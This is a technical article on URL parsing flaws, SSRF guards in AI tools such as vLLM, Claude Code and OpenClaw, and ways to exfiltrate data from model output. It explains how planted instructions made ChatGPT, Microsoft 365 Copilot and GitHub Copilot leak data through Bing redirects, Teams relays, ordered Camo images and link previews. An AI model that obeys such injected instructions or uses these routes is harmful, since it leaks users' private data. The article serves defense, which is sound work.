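According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), this failed because Requests parses addresses with urllib3, which handles backslashes differently from urllib. The check took the host from after the @ sign and found it on the list, while Requests contacted the host before the backslash. An attacker with access to the API could therefore make the server send requests inside its own network. The entry's example is llm-d, a system that runs vLLM in many connected containers, where false reports to an internal management address could make the system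 unstable.

This flaw is CVE-2026-24779, published on January 27, 2026 with a severity of 7.1 out of 10. The developers fixed it by having the check parse every address with urllib3, as Requests does.

The asynchronous client, aiohttp, relied on yarl instead of urllib3. OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026) describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-25960, which appeared on March 9. The new check took the host from before the backslash and approved it, but yarl takes the host from after the @ sign, so aiohttp contacted that one instead.

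| vLLM's code | Check | Synchronous client | Asynchronous client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the January fix | After the @ sign | Before the backslash | After the @ sign |
| After the January fix | Before the backslash | Before the backslash | After the @ sign |
| After the March fix | Before the backslash | Before the backslash | Before the backslash |

The January entry lists both download methods as affected. But for this kind of address, the original check and the asynchronous client seem to have read the same host, because urllib and yarl both take it from after the @ sign. If so, the January fix removed the mismatch for the synchronous client but introduced one for the asynchronous client. A test of only the synchronous client would have passed.

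The March fix no longer depends on the clients having the same parser as the check. In simplified form, the change was one line:

```
parsed = parse_url(url)
check_host(parsed.hostname)

fetch(url)           # before the March fix
fetch(parsed.url)    # after the March fix
```

Both clients now receive an address that urllib3 writes out from the parts it has just checked. In that address, a slash follows the approved host and the backslash appears in the path as `%5C`, so yarl reaches the slash first and ends the host where urllib3 did. vLLM's later source code still works this way.

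Tsai had similarly advised developers in 2017 to use only the checked IP address and hostname and not to reuse the input URL. The approach still works only if yarl parses urllib3's output correctly. This is much easier to achieve than agreement on everything an attacker might write, because urllib3 encodes or removes many of the characters that parsers interpret differently. According to the documentation in urllib3's source code, though, a rewritten address "should more or less round-trip", meaning that parsing it again should give the same parts.

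The January entry oversimplifies when it attributes the disagreement to one Python parser following RFC 3986 and the other following WHATWG. The documentation for Python's *urllib.parse* describes the module as designed to match an internet RFC, and Kallus and Smith note that urllib3 is claimed to comply with RFC 3986. At a backslash, urllib3 ends the host where a WHATWG parser would, but it then encodes the backslash instead of treating it as a slash, so it follows neither standard fully. A developer who chose two libraries because both were said to follow the RFC could still have ended up with this vulnerability.

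The published version numbers are also inconsistent. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) places the January fix in version 0.14.1, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) places it in 0.15.1. The March entry lists only versions 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected, so someone running 0.14.1 or 0.15.0 might wrongly conclude that neither flaw applies. Those versions should have the March flaw if they contain the January fix, and they still have the January flaw if they don't. Version 0.17.0 fixes both.

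Assessors rated the March flaw's severity at only 5.4, mainly because they expected it to leak less private data, although it also let an attacker reach internal services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of it as of March 10.

A third flaw followed in April, in vLLM's batch runner, which processes files containing many requests. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026) describes how the runner downloaded audio from any address in the file. Corgea's *vLLM* reproduces the code, which parsed each address only to find its scheme and never checked the host. The flaw was a missing check rather than a parser differential. The project already contained repaired code for images and other media, but the batch runner did not use it, so the earlier repair did not protect it.

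### Claude Code's trusted domains

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a flaw that is easy to mistake for a parser differential. Its page-fetching tool, WebFetch, could load pages from a list of trusted domains, such as Python's documentation site, without asking the user. The address comes from the model, which may have read planted instructions.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052*, Claude Code recognised trusted domains with `startsWith()`, which tests whether one piece of text begins with another. This is a poor test for domain names because control over a name depends on its right-hand end. For example, `images.example.co` begins with `images.example`, but it belongs to whoever registered `example.co`. An attacker could register a domain and create a name under it that began with a trusted one. Claude Code would then send requests to the attacker's server without asking the user,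 and the requested addresses could contain private data.

The comparison would have accepted this host even if Claude Code and its HTTP client had extracted the same host, so replacing the parser would not have helped. A filter should accept a host only if it equals a trusted domain or, where the policy also permits subdomains, ends with a full stop followed by that domain. Without the full stop, `myimages.example` would pass as a subdomain of `images.example`.

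Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared on February 3, 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026). The entry gives the flaw a severity of 7.1, the same as vLLM's January flaw.

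## Numeric addresses written in unusual forms

The host in a web address can be an IP address instead of a name. Guards on fetching tools usually refuse IP addresses that belong to the server itself or to its private network, because a request to one of them could be an SSRF attack. But software accepts several spellings of the same IP address, and a guard that looks only for the usual spelling will miss the others.

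### The number behind an IPv4 address

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. People usually write it in dotted decimal, which divides the 32 bits into four groups of eight and gives each group as a number from 0 to 255. The address *a*.*b*.*c*.*d* therefore stands for

*n* = *a* × 2²⁴ + *b* × 2¹⁶ + *c* × 2⁸ + *d*.

The loopback address, which a machine uses to contact itself, is 127.0.0.1. Its two middle groups are zero, so

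*n* = 127 × 2²⁴ + 1 = 2130706433.

The other spellings date from the early internet. Nick, a contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG, explains that nobody had formally specified the IPv4 address format, so parts of the networking code in BSD, an early version of Unix, accepted integers, octal and hexadecimal numbers, and incomplete addresses. An IETF draft on the notation likewise describes the historical definitions as loose and says they were minor parts of standards on other subjects.

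RFC 3986, *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, has a short section on these rare formats. Berners-Lee (2005) explains there that many programs convert the host with system routines such as `inet_aton()`, which often accept far more than dotted decimal. If an address has fewer than four numbers, the last one fills all the remaining bits. Some routines also read numbers starting with `0x` as hexadecimal and those with a leading zero as octal. The spellings below all stand for 192.0.2.1, an address reserved for documentation.

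| Form | Spelling | How the routine reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Dotted decimal | `192.0.2.1` | Each number fills 8 bits |
| Three numbers | `192.0.513` | The last number fills 16 bits (2 × 256 + 1) |
| Two numbers | `192.513` | The last number fills 24 bits |
| Integer | `3221225985` | The number fills all 32 bits |
| Hexadecimal | `0xC0000201` | The same integer in base 16 |
| Octal | `0300.0.2.1` | The leading zero puts the first number in base 8 |

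A leading zero can mark a number as octal, but Nick points out that an early standard also wrote ordinary decimal addresses with leading zeros, so a parser cannot always tell which base the writer meant. The address `192.0.2.010` refers to the machine at `192.0.2.8` if the last number is octal and to a different machine, at `192.0.2.10`, if it is decimal.

### Converting, rejecting or treating as a name

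Browsers convert the unusual forms to dotted decimal. WHATWG's *URL* standard gives the procedure:

1. The parser splits the host at the full stops. If the last part consists of digits or is a hexadecimal number, the parser treats the whole host as an IPv4 address. Otherwise it treats the host as a domain name.
2. It reads each part as hexadecimal, octal or decimal, depending on how the part begins.
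3. It stops with an error if there are more than four parts, if a part is not a valid number, or if any part except the last is greater than 255. With *k* parts, the last must be less than 256⁵⁻ᵏ.
4. It adds the parts together, each multiplied by the power of 256 for its position, to get a 32-bit number.
5. When it writes the address out again, it divides this number repeatedly by 256 and uses the remainders as the four decimal numbers, from right to left.

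For `192.513`, the fourth step gives 192 × 256³ + 513 = 3221225985. The remainders are 1, 2, 0 and 192, so the result is `192.0.2.1`. Mozilla's Firefox code also builds a 32-bit number and prints it as four decimal numbers.

The WHATWG standard did not always include this procedure. In a 2014 discussion on W3C's bug tracker, a contributor asked whether browsers should reject the unusual forms, normalise them, or look them up as names. The standard had an IPv4 parser by July 2015, when van Kesteren (2015) described the forms as "no longer non-standard, though still non-conforming", meaning that browsers have to accept them even though authors should not write them.

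Under the standard, most of these oddities are validation errors, which a program can report without stopping. These include addresses with too few parts or with hexadecimal numbers, but `09` makes parsing fail because 9 is not an octal digit. In July 2026, van Kesteren proposed a new validation error for hosts with digits or dots from outside the basic Latin character set, such as the wide digits used in East Asian typography. The parser had been converting these hosts to ordinary IPv4 addresses without a warning. The standard now includes the error, but the parser still accepts the address.

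Stricter software doesn't convert these forms. According to OpenBSD's manual, `inet_pton()`, which is newer than `inet_aton()`, requires all four parts. RFC 3986 permits only dotted decimal without leading zeros for IPv4 addresses, but its grammar also lets a host be a registered name, which can consist of digits and full stops. A parser that follows the grammar exactly therefore reads `3221225985` as a name.

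This last reading is risky in a guard. Suppose 192.0.2.1 is on the guard's denylist and the model requests a page from `3221225985`. The guard classifies the host as a name, doesn't find it on the list and approves the request. The HTTP client passes the same text to a system routine, which converts it to 192.0.2.1 without looking up a name. The guard's reading *F*(*s*) therefore contains a name where the client's reading *C*(*s*) contains a forbidden IP address. A guard that rejected the host as malformed would have blocked the request.

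Karl, a contributor to WHATWG's issue tracker, argued that the two URL standards should agree on which hosts are names and which are IPv4 addresses, because mismatches between parts of a system can enable SSRF. He noted that the IETF has promised since the late 1990s that top-level domains, such as `com`, will never begin with a digit. A guard can therefore refuse any host whose last part begins with a digit, unless the host is in ordinary dotted decimal, while blocking almost no legitimate links.

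### Checking the number instead of the text

Berners-Lee recommends converting an IP address to a number before filtering, and warns against testing the beginning or end of the text. Guards usually have to refuse whole ranges of addresses. The range `127.0.0.0/8`, for example, contains every address whose first 8 bits match those of 127.0.0.0. In general, an address *n* belongs to a range that starts at *b* and fixes the first *k* bits if

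⌊*n* / 2³²⁻ᵏ⌋ = ⌊*b* / 2³²⁻ᵏ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the loopback address, 2130706433 / 2²⁴ rounds down to 127, so it is in the range. The result is the same for every spelling, because the parser has already converted them all to one number.

A text test for hosts that begin with `127.` would miss the integer. A similar test for `10.`, a common private range, would block the harmless name `10.example.co`. A single text prefix also cannot describe some ranges, such as `198.18.0.0/15`, which runs from 198.18.0.0 to 198.19.255.255.

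Ready-made libraries can misclassify addresses written in unusual forms. According to Debian's *CVE-2024-29415*, the JavaScript package `ip` classified several spellings of non-public addresses as public because an earlier flaw was not completely fixed. Debian lists corrected builds in its newer releases but still marks two older releases as vulnerable.

### IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 addresses

An IPv6 address is a 128-bit number. Its usual notation has eight groups of 16 bits, in hexadecimal, with colons between them. A writer can omit leading zeros in each group and replace one run of zero groups with a double colon. These three lines are the same address:

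```
2001:0db8:0000:0000:0000:0000:0000:0001
2001:db8:0:0:0:0:0:1
2001:db8::1
```

In a URL, an IPv6 address goes in square brackets. The IETF's RFC 4291 defines how the address is written. In June 2026, domenic, a contributor to WHATWG's tracker, complained in *RFC 4291 is not really sufficient to define "valid IPv6-address string"* that the RFC has no formal grammar and leaves it unclear whether leading zeros are allowed. WHATWG now tells authors to leave them out, but its parser still accepts them in the hexadecimal groups.

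The parser also writes every IPv6 address in one form, with lowercase letters, no leading zeros, and a double colon in place of the longest run of two or more zero groups. Different spellings of the same 128-bit number therefore produce identical text.

That is not enough for a guard, because a different 128-bit number can lead to the same machine. Some IPv6 addresses contain an IPv4 address. The commonest kind is an IPv4-mapped address, which lets a program handle both versions through one interface. It consists of 80 zero bits, 16 one bits and the 32 bits of the IPv4 address. Here are two spellings of the mapped address for 192.0.2.1:

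```
::ffff:192.0.2.1
::ffff:c000:201
```

The IPv6 address `::ffff:192.0.2.1` can also be written `::ffff:c000:201`. When a program connects to this address, the operating system normally opens an IPv4 connection to 192.0.2.1. WHATWG's parser converts the first spelling to the second but keeps the result as an IPv6 address, so a guard that compares the parser's output with a list of IPv4 addresses will find no match.

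To recover the IPv4 address, the guard has to take the last two groups and split each into two bytes:

```
high = groups[6]      # c000 in the example
low  = groups[7]      # 0201

ipv4 = [high >> 8, high & 255, low >> 8, low & 255]
```

The operation `>> 8` extracts the upper eight bits of a group, and `& 255` extracts the lower eight. The result is 192, 0, 2 and 1, so the guard can apply its IPv4 rules.

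Several other formats date from the long transition between the two versions of the protocol.

| Format | Purpose | Where the IPv4 address is |
|---|---|---|
| NAT64 | Lets IPv6-only machines reach IPv4 servers | Usually in the last two groups |
| 6to4 | Carries IPv6 traffic over IPv4 networks | In the second and third groups |
| Teredo | Does the same for machines behind home routers | In the last two groups, with every bit inverted |
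| ISATAP | Connects IPv6 machines within an organisation's IPv4 network | In the last two groups, after the marker `5efe` |

Most of these addresses reach the machine at the embedded IPv4 address only if the network or operating system supports the format. A guard's developer rarely knows whether it does, especially if other people install the program on their own machines.

### OpenClaw's fetching guard

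OpenClaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-26324* (2026) describes as "a personal AI assistant", has a page-fetching tool called `web_fetch`. A guard is supposed to refuse addresses on the user's own machine or private network. In February and March 2026, the project published five advisories about addresses the guard wrongly allowed.

| What the guard missed | Advisory | Severity | Fixed in | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
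| IPv4-mapped addresses | February 17 | 7.5 (high) | 2026.2.14 | Unrecognised spelling |
| IPv6 multicast addresses | March 3 | 6.3 (medium) | 2026.2.25 | Incomplete denylist |
| ISATAP addresses | March 4 | 6.9 (medium) | 2026.2.19 | Unrecognised spelling |
| Several special-use IPv4 ranges | March 4 | 5.3 or 6.9 (medium) | 2026.2.22 | Incomplete denylist |
| Four special-use IPv6 ranges | March 31 | 3.1 (low) | 2026.3.28 | Incomplete denylist |

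OpenClaw's version numbers follow the calendar, so most of the fixes were probably available before the advisories appeared.

OSV's *GHSA-jrvc-8ff5-2f9f* (2026) describes a guard that did not consistently detect private IPv4 addresses inside IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses written in full, without the double colon. A request could therefore reach the local machine, the private network or a cloud server's metadata service. This was a parser differential because the guard and the operating system interpreted the same address as different destinations.

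A later change, OpenClaw's *fix(security): block SSRF IPv6 transition bypasses*, extended the decoding to NAT64, 6to4 and Teredo. The code splits an IPv6 address into its eight groups, identifies its format, and extracts the IPv4 address from the position that format uses. The project's tests check that the guard still permits an IPv6 address that contains a public IPv4 address. This matters on IPv6-only networks, where looking up an ordinary website may return a NAT64 address.

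The same change also fixed how the guard handles IPv6 addresses it cannot parse. The function that tests for private addresses previously classified them as not private, which let the request continue. It now classifies them as private, so the guard refuses the request. This will sometimes block a harmless address, but an attacker can no longer bypass the guard with an address it fails to parse.

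ISATAP was still missing. According to OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026), the next fix added it and sent the relevant checks for hostnames and IP addresses through one shared function. The advisory rates the flaw as medium because an attacker would first have to get a URL into one of the fetching tools, and could then usually only attempt to reach the internal network. OpenClaw's separate fixes for the transition formats show that even after decoding removes differences in spelling, the guard still needs a rule for every format that can contain an IPv4 address.

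### Ranges that were missing from the list

In the other three cases, the guard read the address correctly but had no rule against it, so these were policy gaps rather than parser differentials. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28* classifies the flaw in the IPv6 ranges as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", which is more precise than the general SSRF category in the project's own advisory.

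OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026) reports that the IPv4 check missed some of the ranges that internet standards reserve for special uses, including `198.18.0.0/15`, which is meant for testing the performance of network equipment. The project added ranges and consolidated its address checks so that different parts of the program classify addresses the same way. OSV's *GHSA-g86v-f9qv-rh6m* (2026) describes the equivalent gap for IPv6, where the guard treated four special-use ranges as public.

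Multicast addresses, which each stand for a group of machines, were also missing, according to OSV's *GHSA-h97f-6pqj-q452* (2026). The project considered adding them a minor improvement because its fetching tools use only HTTP and HTTPS. These protocols normally run over a connection between two machines, so a request to a multicast address would be unlikely to get an answer.

The severity scores for these flaws are not very reliable. The advisory on the IPv4 ranges has "Low severity" in its text but two medium scores. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.22* scores the same flaw at 2.3, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-32019* (2026) gives it 7.4, a high score. GitLab's score is based on an attacker also being able to alter data and disrupt other systems, whereas the advisory's 5.3 is based on only a limited leak of information. For the IPv6 ranges, OSV's *CVE-2026-41361* (2026) has a score of 5.1 instead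 of the original 3.1, partly because it uses a newer version of the scoring system. What an attacker could reach depends mostly on what else is on the user's network, which no general score can take into account.

A denylist of IP addresses needs a complete and current source, such as the official registries of special-purpose ranges that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps for IPv4 and IPv6. IETF's *Special-Purpose IP Address Registries* sets out the entries, and its later *Updates to the Special-Purpose IP Address Registries* defines the term "globally reachable". A guard for a tool that only needs public websites can refuse every range in the registries that is not marked as globally reachable, instead of relying on a developer to remember which ranges are private.

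Software that copies the IANA registries must be updated when they change. Python's standard `ipaddress` module has properties that indicate whether an address is private or global. Larson (2024) reported in *[CVE-2024-4032] Incorrect IPv4 and IPv6 private ranges* that some of their values no longer matched the registries. Python 3.12.4 corrected them. A guard that used the module properly would still have misclassified some addresses until someone updated Python.

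For IPv6, a guard can also replace most of its denylist with an allowlist. IANA has so far assigned ordinary public addresses only from `2000::/3`, one eighth of the IPv6 address space. A guard that permits only this block rejects multicast without a separate rule. It still has to exclude the special-use ranges inside the block, decode the 6to4 and Teredo addresses there, and make an exception for NAT64 if the network uses it.

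Blocking special-use ranges can break some unusual networks in which a proxy gives each website a made-up address from the testing range or from an IPv6 range for private networks. OpenClaw's *Web fetch* documentation describes a separate setting to permit each range, and advises users to leave both settings off unless their proxy owns the addresses and enforces its own rules on destinations.

### Looking a name up only once

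Most hosts are given as names, and a guard has to look a name up in the domain name system (DNS) before it can check the IP address. If the HTTP client then looks up the same name again, it may get a different answer. Large websites change their answers to spread traffic between machines. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls a domain can return a public address to the guard and a private one to the client.

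*A*(*h*, *t*) is the set of addresses that the system returns for host *h* at time *t*. The guard checks *A*(*h*, *t*₁), but the client connects to an address in *A*(*h*, *t*₂). Both programs read the same host from the URL, so there is no parser differential. This case fits MITRE's category for time-of-check time-of-use flaws exactly, whereas streamed answers fit it only loosely.

The remedy, known as DNS pinning, is to look the name up once and use the result for both purposes:

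1. The guard extracts the host and looks up its addresses.
2. It converts each address to a number, decodes any embedded IPv4 address, and refuses the request if any result is forbidden.
3. The client connects to one of the checked addresses without another lookup. It still uses the original name to verify the website's certificate and to tell the server which site it wants.

The client must repeat these steps for every redirect. The procedure also handles unusual IPv4 spellings, because the lookup routine converts a numeric host to an address without querying the domain name system. The client then connects to the number that the guard checked, so it doesn't matter whether the two would have read the text differently. The 2014 discussion on W3C's tracker mentions this approach, in which a program connects directly to a 32-bit address from its URL parser.

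OpenClaw had to fix this problem in several places. VulDB's *openclaw <=2026-1-26 SSRF* (2026) describes how `web_fetch` checked a hostname and then made the request separately, so the hostname could resolve to a different address in between. The report reached VulDB in April and links to a fix in OpenClaw's code.

Pinning could also fail when the user had configured a proxy, a server that makes requests on a program's behalf. OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026), published on March 3 with a severity of 6.1, explains that the guard looked up and checked the host, but the request could then go through the proxy instead of to the checked address. Version 2026.3.2 keeps pinning for untrusted URLs and uses the proxy only if the operator explicitly opts in for trusted destinations.

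OpenClaw can also control a full browser, which looks up hostnames itself. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35639 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces an April advisory reporting that the guard could approve one address while Chromium connected to another. Version 2026.4.10 fixed this by making the guard, under a restrictive policy, refuse any hostname not on the allowlist, so attackers can no longer use their own domains. The fix does not use pinning. OSV's *CVE-2026-43582* (2026) scores the flaw at 4.9, while the advisory scores it at 6.3.

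OpenClaw's documentation now describes local DNS pinning as the normal path for `web_fetch`. An operator can still let a trusted proxy do the lookup, in which case OpenClaw checks only the hostname. The documentation recommends this only if the operator controls the proxy and the proxy applies its own rules after the lookup, because only the proxy then has the final IP address.

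## Addresses read correctly that still lead somewhere else

DNS pinning makes an HTTP client connect to the machine that its guard approved, but that machine may then redirect the client to another host or fetch another address itself. A messaging app may also fetch a link automatically, even if the filter was designed for links that people click. In each case, private data can reach an outsider even though the filter identified the host correctly.

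### Redirects

A redirect is a response in which a web server gives another address instead of a page. Browsers and most HTTP clients request the new address automatically. Websites use redirects for pages that have moved, for logins and for counting clicks. Many redirects have a fixed destination, but an open redirect takes its destination from the link, so whoever writes the link decides where the visitor goes.

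Let *h*₀ be the host in the model's answer, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ the hosts that the redirects lead to, and *L* the allowlist. A filter that examines the answer tests only whether *h*₀ ∈ *L*, but the product needs

*h*ᵢ ∈ *L* for every *i* from 0 to *n*.

The filter can't safely follow the link to find the later hosts, because that request would already send the address, and any private data in it, to the servers along the way. A server can also respond differently to the filter than to the user's browser.

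A browser can check each redirect as it happens. Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Spec*, an early design text for CSP, required the policy to permit every address in a chain of redirects. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the current draft, works the same way. In one of its examples, a page whose policy allows images from `example.com` tries to load that site's login address as an image. The site redirects to an identity provider on another host, and the browser blocks the request to that host.

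The rule is weaker for paths. A CSP entry can permit a single directory on a host, but after a redirect the browser ignores the path and compares only the scheme, host and port. Otherwise a hostile page could learn where another site redirects its visitors by trying different policies and observing which requests the browser blocked. W3C calls this a necessary compromise. Developers therefore can't rely on a path in the CSP to keep image requests away from a host's other features.

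### ChatGPT's link check

OpenAI's check on addresses in ChatGPT's answers, called `url_safe`, failed because of redirects. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), ChatGPT sent the address of any link or image in an answer to OpenAI's servers for a safety check and left out any address that failed. The researchers inferred from their tests that the result depended on the domain, any subdomain, the parameters in the address and the conversation so far.

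ChatGPT always accepted addresses on bing.com. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, uses tracking links on its own domain for its search results, and these redirect the visitor to the site listed. Any site in Bing's index therefore had a Bing address that ChatGPT would accept. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) calls this "essentially an open redirect as a service".

That description slightly overstates what the attacker can do, because outsiders can't alter Bing's tracking links and so can't add new data to one. The researchers instead prepared a set of links and had ChatGPT choose among them, so that the order of the requests carried the data. Each choice from *m* addresses conveys up to log₂ *m* bits, so *k* requests convey up to *k* log₂ *m*. With 32 addresses, that is 5 bits per request, and four requests can carry a six-digit login code, which contains just under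 20 bits. Inspecting each address for secrets would not reveal the leak, because none of the addresses contains any.

OpenAI's check identified the host correctly but mistakenly treated every site that Bing links to as if it were Bing. A CSP with a short list of allowed image hosts would have blocked the redirected images, though not links that the user clicked. The images in Tenable's tests loaded, so ChatGPT's page probably had no such list.

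It is harder to establish what OpenAI fixed. Tenable reported the bypass on December 10, 2024, and had asked for updates six times by March 4, 2025. That is the last date in its advisory, which lists the flaw as unresolved. The next sign of a change is in Tenable's advisory on a related flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), which describes links that submitted a prompt to ChatGPT as soon as someone opened them. OpenAI replied on July 11 that it had improved the link check and added protection against automatic submission.

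Rehberger had found other ways past the same check. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he writes that further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. Tenable published all seven of its findings on November 5 and reported that OpenAI had worked with it to fix some of them, but that several still worked with GPT-5. Neither Tenable nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* says whether the Bing exemption was among those fixed. The crawler-based rule that OpenAI described in January 2026 checks the exact address instead of trusting a domain.

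### Relays on the allowlist

After a redirect, the browser makes the second request and can apply the page's CSP to it. A relay makes the second request itself:

1. The browser requests an address on a permitted host. The query contains a second address.
2. The service on that host reads the second address and requests it from its own servers.
3. The outsider's server receives the request and logs the address, including any private data in it.

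The browser contacts only the permitted host, so the CSP has nothing to block. Companies run these services for ordinary reasons, such as making thumbnails or previewing shared pages.

Both of the Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks ended this way. EchoLeak, the email attack that also got past Copilot's link redaction, used a Microsoft Teams preview service as its relay. To find a relay, the researchers went through the hosts that the CSP permitted, concentrating on SharePoint and Teams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral add that the researchers explored a fetching feature in SharePoint before choosing the one in Teams.

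A year later, SearchLeak, in which an image loaded before Copilot's guardrail ran, used Bing. When someone searches Bing by giving a picture's address, Bing's servers download the picture to analyse it. Varonis classifies this step as SSRF. It's an unusual case because SSRF normally lets an outsider reach a machine behind a firewall, whereas here the attacker already owned the destination and only needed Bing to send it an address.

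Accounts of EchoLeak disagree about whether its last step was a relay or a redirect. Willison's summary of Ravia's write-up calls it an open redirect. Reddy and Gujral describe a Microsoft service fetching the address, but also write that the attacker's log might show either Microsoft's servers or the victim's IP address. A relay is more consistent with the CSP rules, because if the service had redirected the browser, the browser would have checked the new host against the policy and blocked it.

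W3C notes that a CSP can reduce exfiltration by listing the "servers with which a page is allowed to communicate". In both attacks, Copilot's page contacted only servers on its list, but the list didn't cover what those servers would contact in turn.

An output filter could search each link's query string for a second address, but many harmless links contain one, such as a login link that records which page to return to. Services also encode these addresses in different ways. The filter would need a rule for each relay, in effect a denylist of features on other companies' websites.

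GitHub had a relay with a much stricter rule. Its image proxy, Camo, fetches outside images for project pages, but only from addresses that GitHub has signed. When someone saves a page with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a signed Camo address. A model can't produce a valid cryptographic signature, so it can't write a new Camo address with a secret in it.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how GitHub Copilot Chat leaked private code through Camo, GitHub's image proxy. The researcher had GitHub sign addresses in advance, then planted instructions that made Copilot display the images in an order that spelled out the data. Signing limited what each address could contain, but the model could still choose which ones the browser requested. GitHub fixed the flaw by August 14, 2025, by turning off images in Copilot Chat. The remedy is blunt, but users lose little because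 the tool mostly discusses code.

### Link previews

Messaging apps fetch link previews without a click. The companies behind them designed this feature for pages that people share with each other. People rarely paste a link that contains someone's secrets, but a model following planted instructions may write one.

Rehberger's August 2024 Embrace The Red post, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that Slack by default expands links in messages from apps as well as people. To prevent this, a developer has to turn off two settings in each message, one for links and one for media.

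The advice did not reach every developer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) describes a leak through previews in a Slack connector that Anthropic built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. INCIBE rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic had already deprecated the connector, so anyone still running it would do better to replace it than to wait for a patch.

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* extended the warning to personal agents. The company set up a website that logged preview requests and invited people to test their own combinations of agent and app. In its default configuration, OpenClaw leaked data through Telegram, and turning off link previews in OpenClaw's settings stopped the leak. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot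 Studio among the affected platforms. Volunteers' results can show that a combination leaks, but not how common such leaks are.

PromptArmor says messaging companies should let developers control previews, and agent developers should use that control or pass it on to the user. It would also like apps to offer a preview setting for each chat or channel, so that people in a workplace could keep previews in their own conversations but turn them off in the one with the chatbot.

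### Which of these are parser differentials

One test is whether the leak would stop if the filter used the same parser as the program that acts on its output.

| Mechanism | Program that sends the leaking request | Does the page's CSP cover that request? | Parser differential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The browser or HTTP client | Only if the page is loading an image or other resource | No |
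| Relay | The permitted service | No | No |
| Link preview | The messaging app or its servers | No | Only if the filter missed the link |

Redirects are not parser differentials. The host that a redirect leads to often isn't in the text the filter checks. An open redirect does take that host from the link, but the filter and the browser both read it as an ordinary query value. In both cases, the browser gets the next address only from the server's response.

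Relays are more debatable because two programs arguably read the same text differently. The relay, which sends the leaking request, parses the second address in the query as an address, while the filter treats it as an ordinary value. The filter's reading is still correct under both URL standards, and the browser reads the URL the same way. Recognizing the value as a destination requires knowing what this particular service does with it. A better URL parser would not supply that knowledge, so it is more useful to treat a relay as a fault in the allowlist.

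Link previews may or may not involve a parser differential. A filter that follows plain CommonMark treats a web address without brackets as text, whereas a messaging app may turn it into a link and fetch it. This is a parser differential in the strict sense, and the filter would have found the link if it had used the app's parser. If the filter finds the link but permits it on the false assumption that the app won't fetch it until a user clicks, the two programs agree on the structure, and the error is in the filter's policy.

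Like parser differentials, these cases all involve a gap between what the filter checks and what happens afterwards, which is probably why accounts of the same attacks describe both.

### Checking redirects, allowlists and consumers

A fetching tool on a server should turn off automatic redirects and handle each one itself. In outline:

```
for step in range(5):
    check(url)
    response = fetch(url, follow_redirects=False)
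    if not response.is_redirect:
        return response
    url = join(url, response.location)

raise TooManyRedirects
```

The `join` function completes a redirect that gives only a path, and `check` applies the full policy to every redirect, including the rules on IP addresses. The limit of five redirects prevents endless loops. In a browser, the CSP does the equivalent for images and other resources. For links that users click, the product can leave hosts with open redirects off the allowlist, or show the user the whole address first.

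A review of an allowlist should cover what each host does as well as who owns it. Varonis advises treating any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exfiltration route. Such hosts are hard to find when one entry covers many hosts. Copilot's policies permitted every host under a Teams domain in EchoLeak and every host under bing.com in SearchLeak, so a reviewer would have had to know every service Microsoft ran there, including any it added later. A separate host that serves only the product's own stored images is much easier to check. The review should also cover the lists for scripts, fonts and other resources, because the W3C warns that a CSP prevents exfiltration only as well as its least restrictive list.

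Developers also need a list of every program that receives the model's output. Embrace The Red reports that ChatGPT's link check was at first missing from some of OpenAI's own products, including the macOS and iOS apps. An agent that can send messages adds more programs to the list. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365, could send its user emails and Teams messages containing outside images without asking for approval. The images loaded when the user opened the message in Outlook or Teams, outside the Cowork window. PromptArmor presents this as a risk of the design, not a specific bug, and recommends that administrators restrict which files users, and therefore the agent, can reach.

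## Reducing output to one agreed form before checking it

Redirects and relays depend on other companies' servers, but a parser differential usually arises between two programs that the product's own developers chose. They can prevent most of these differentials by changing what the filter passes on. Instead of checking the model's text and forwarding it, the filter writes new text in canonical form, the one agreed spelling that replaces all equivalent spellings of a value. The procedure has six steps:

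1. Parse the model's text once, into a syntax tree or the separate parts of an address.
2. Reject anything ambiguous, such as an address that the URL grammar does not permit.
3. Reduce the parsed value to canonical form.
4. Apply the policy to that value, not to the text.
5. Write a new string from the value.
6. Pass on only the new string, or the value itself, and discard the model's text.

### Why the order matters

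MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order* describes a product that checks its input before canonicalising it, and so can't detect data that becomes invalid only after canonicalisation. For example, if a denylist holds a hostname in lowercase and the model writes it in capitals, the filter finds no match. A later step then converts the name to lowercase, which produces the forbidden host.

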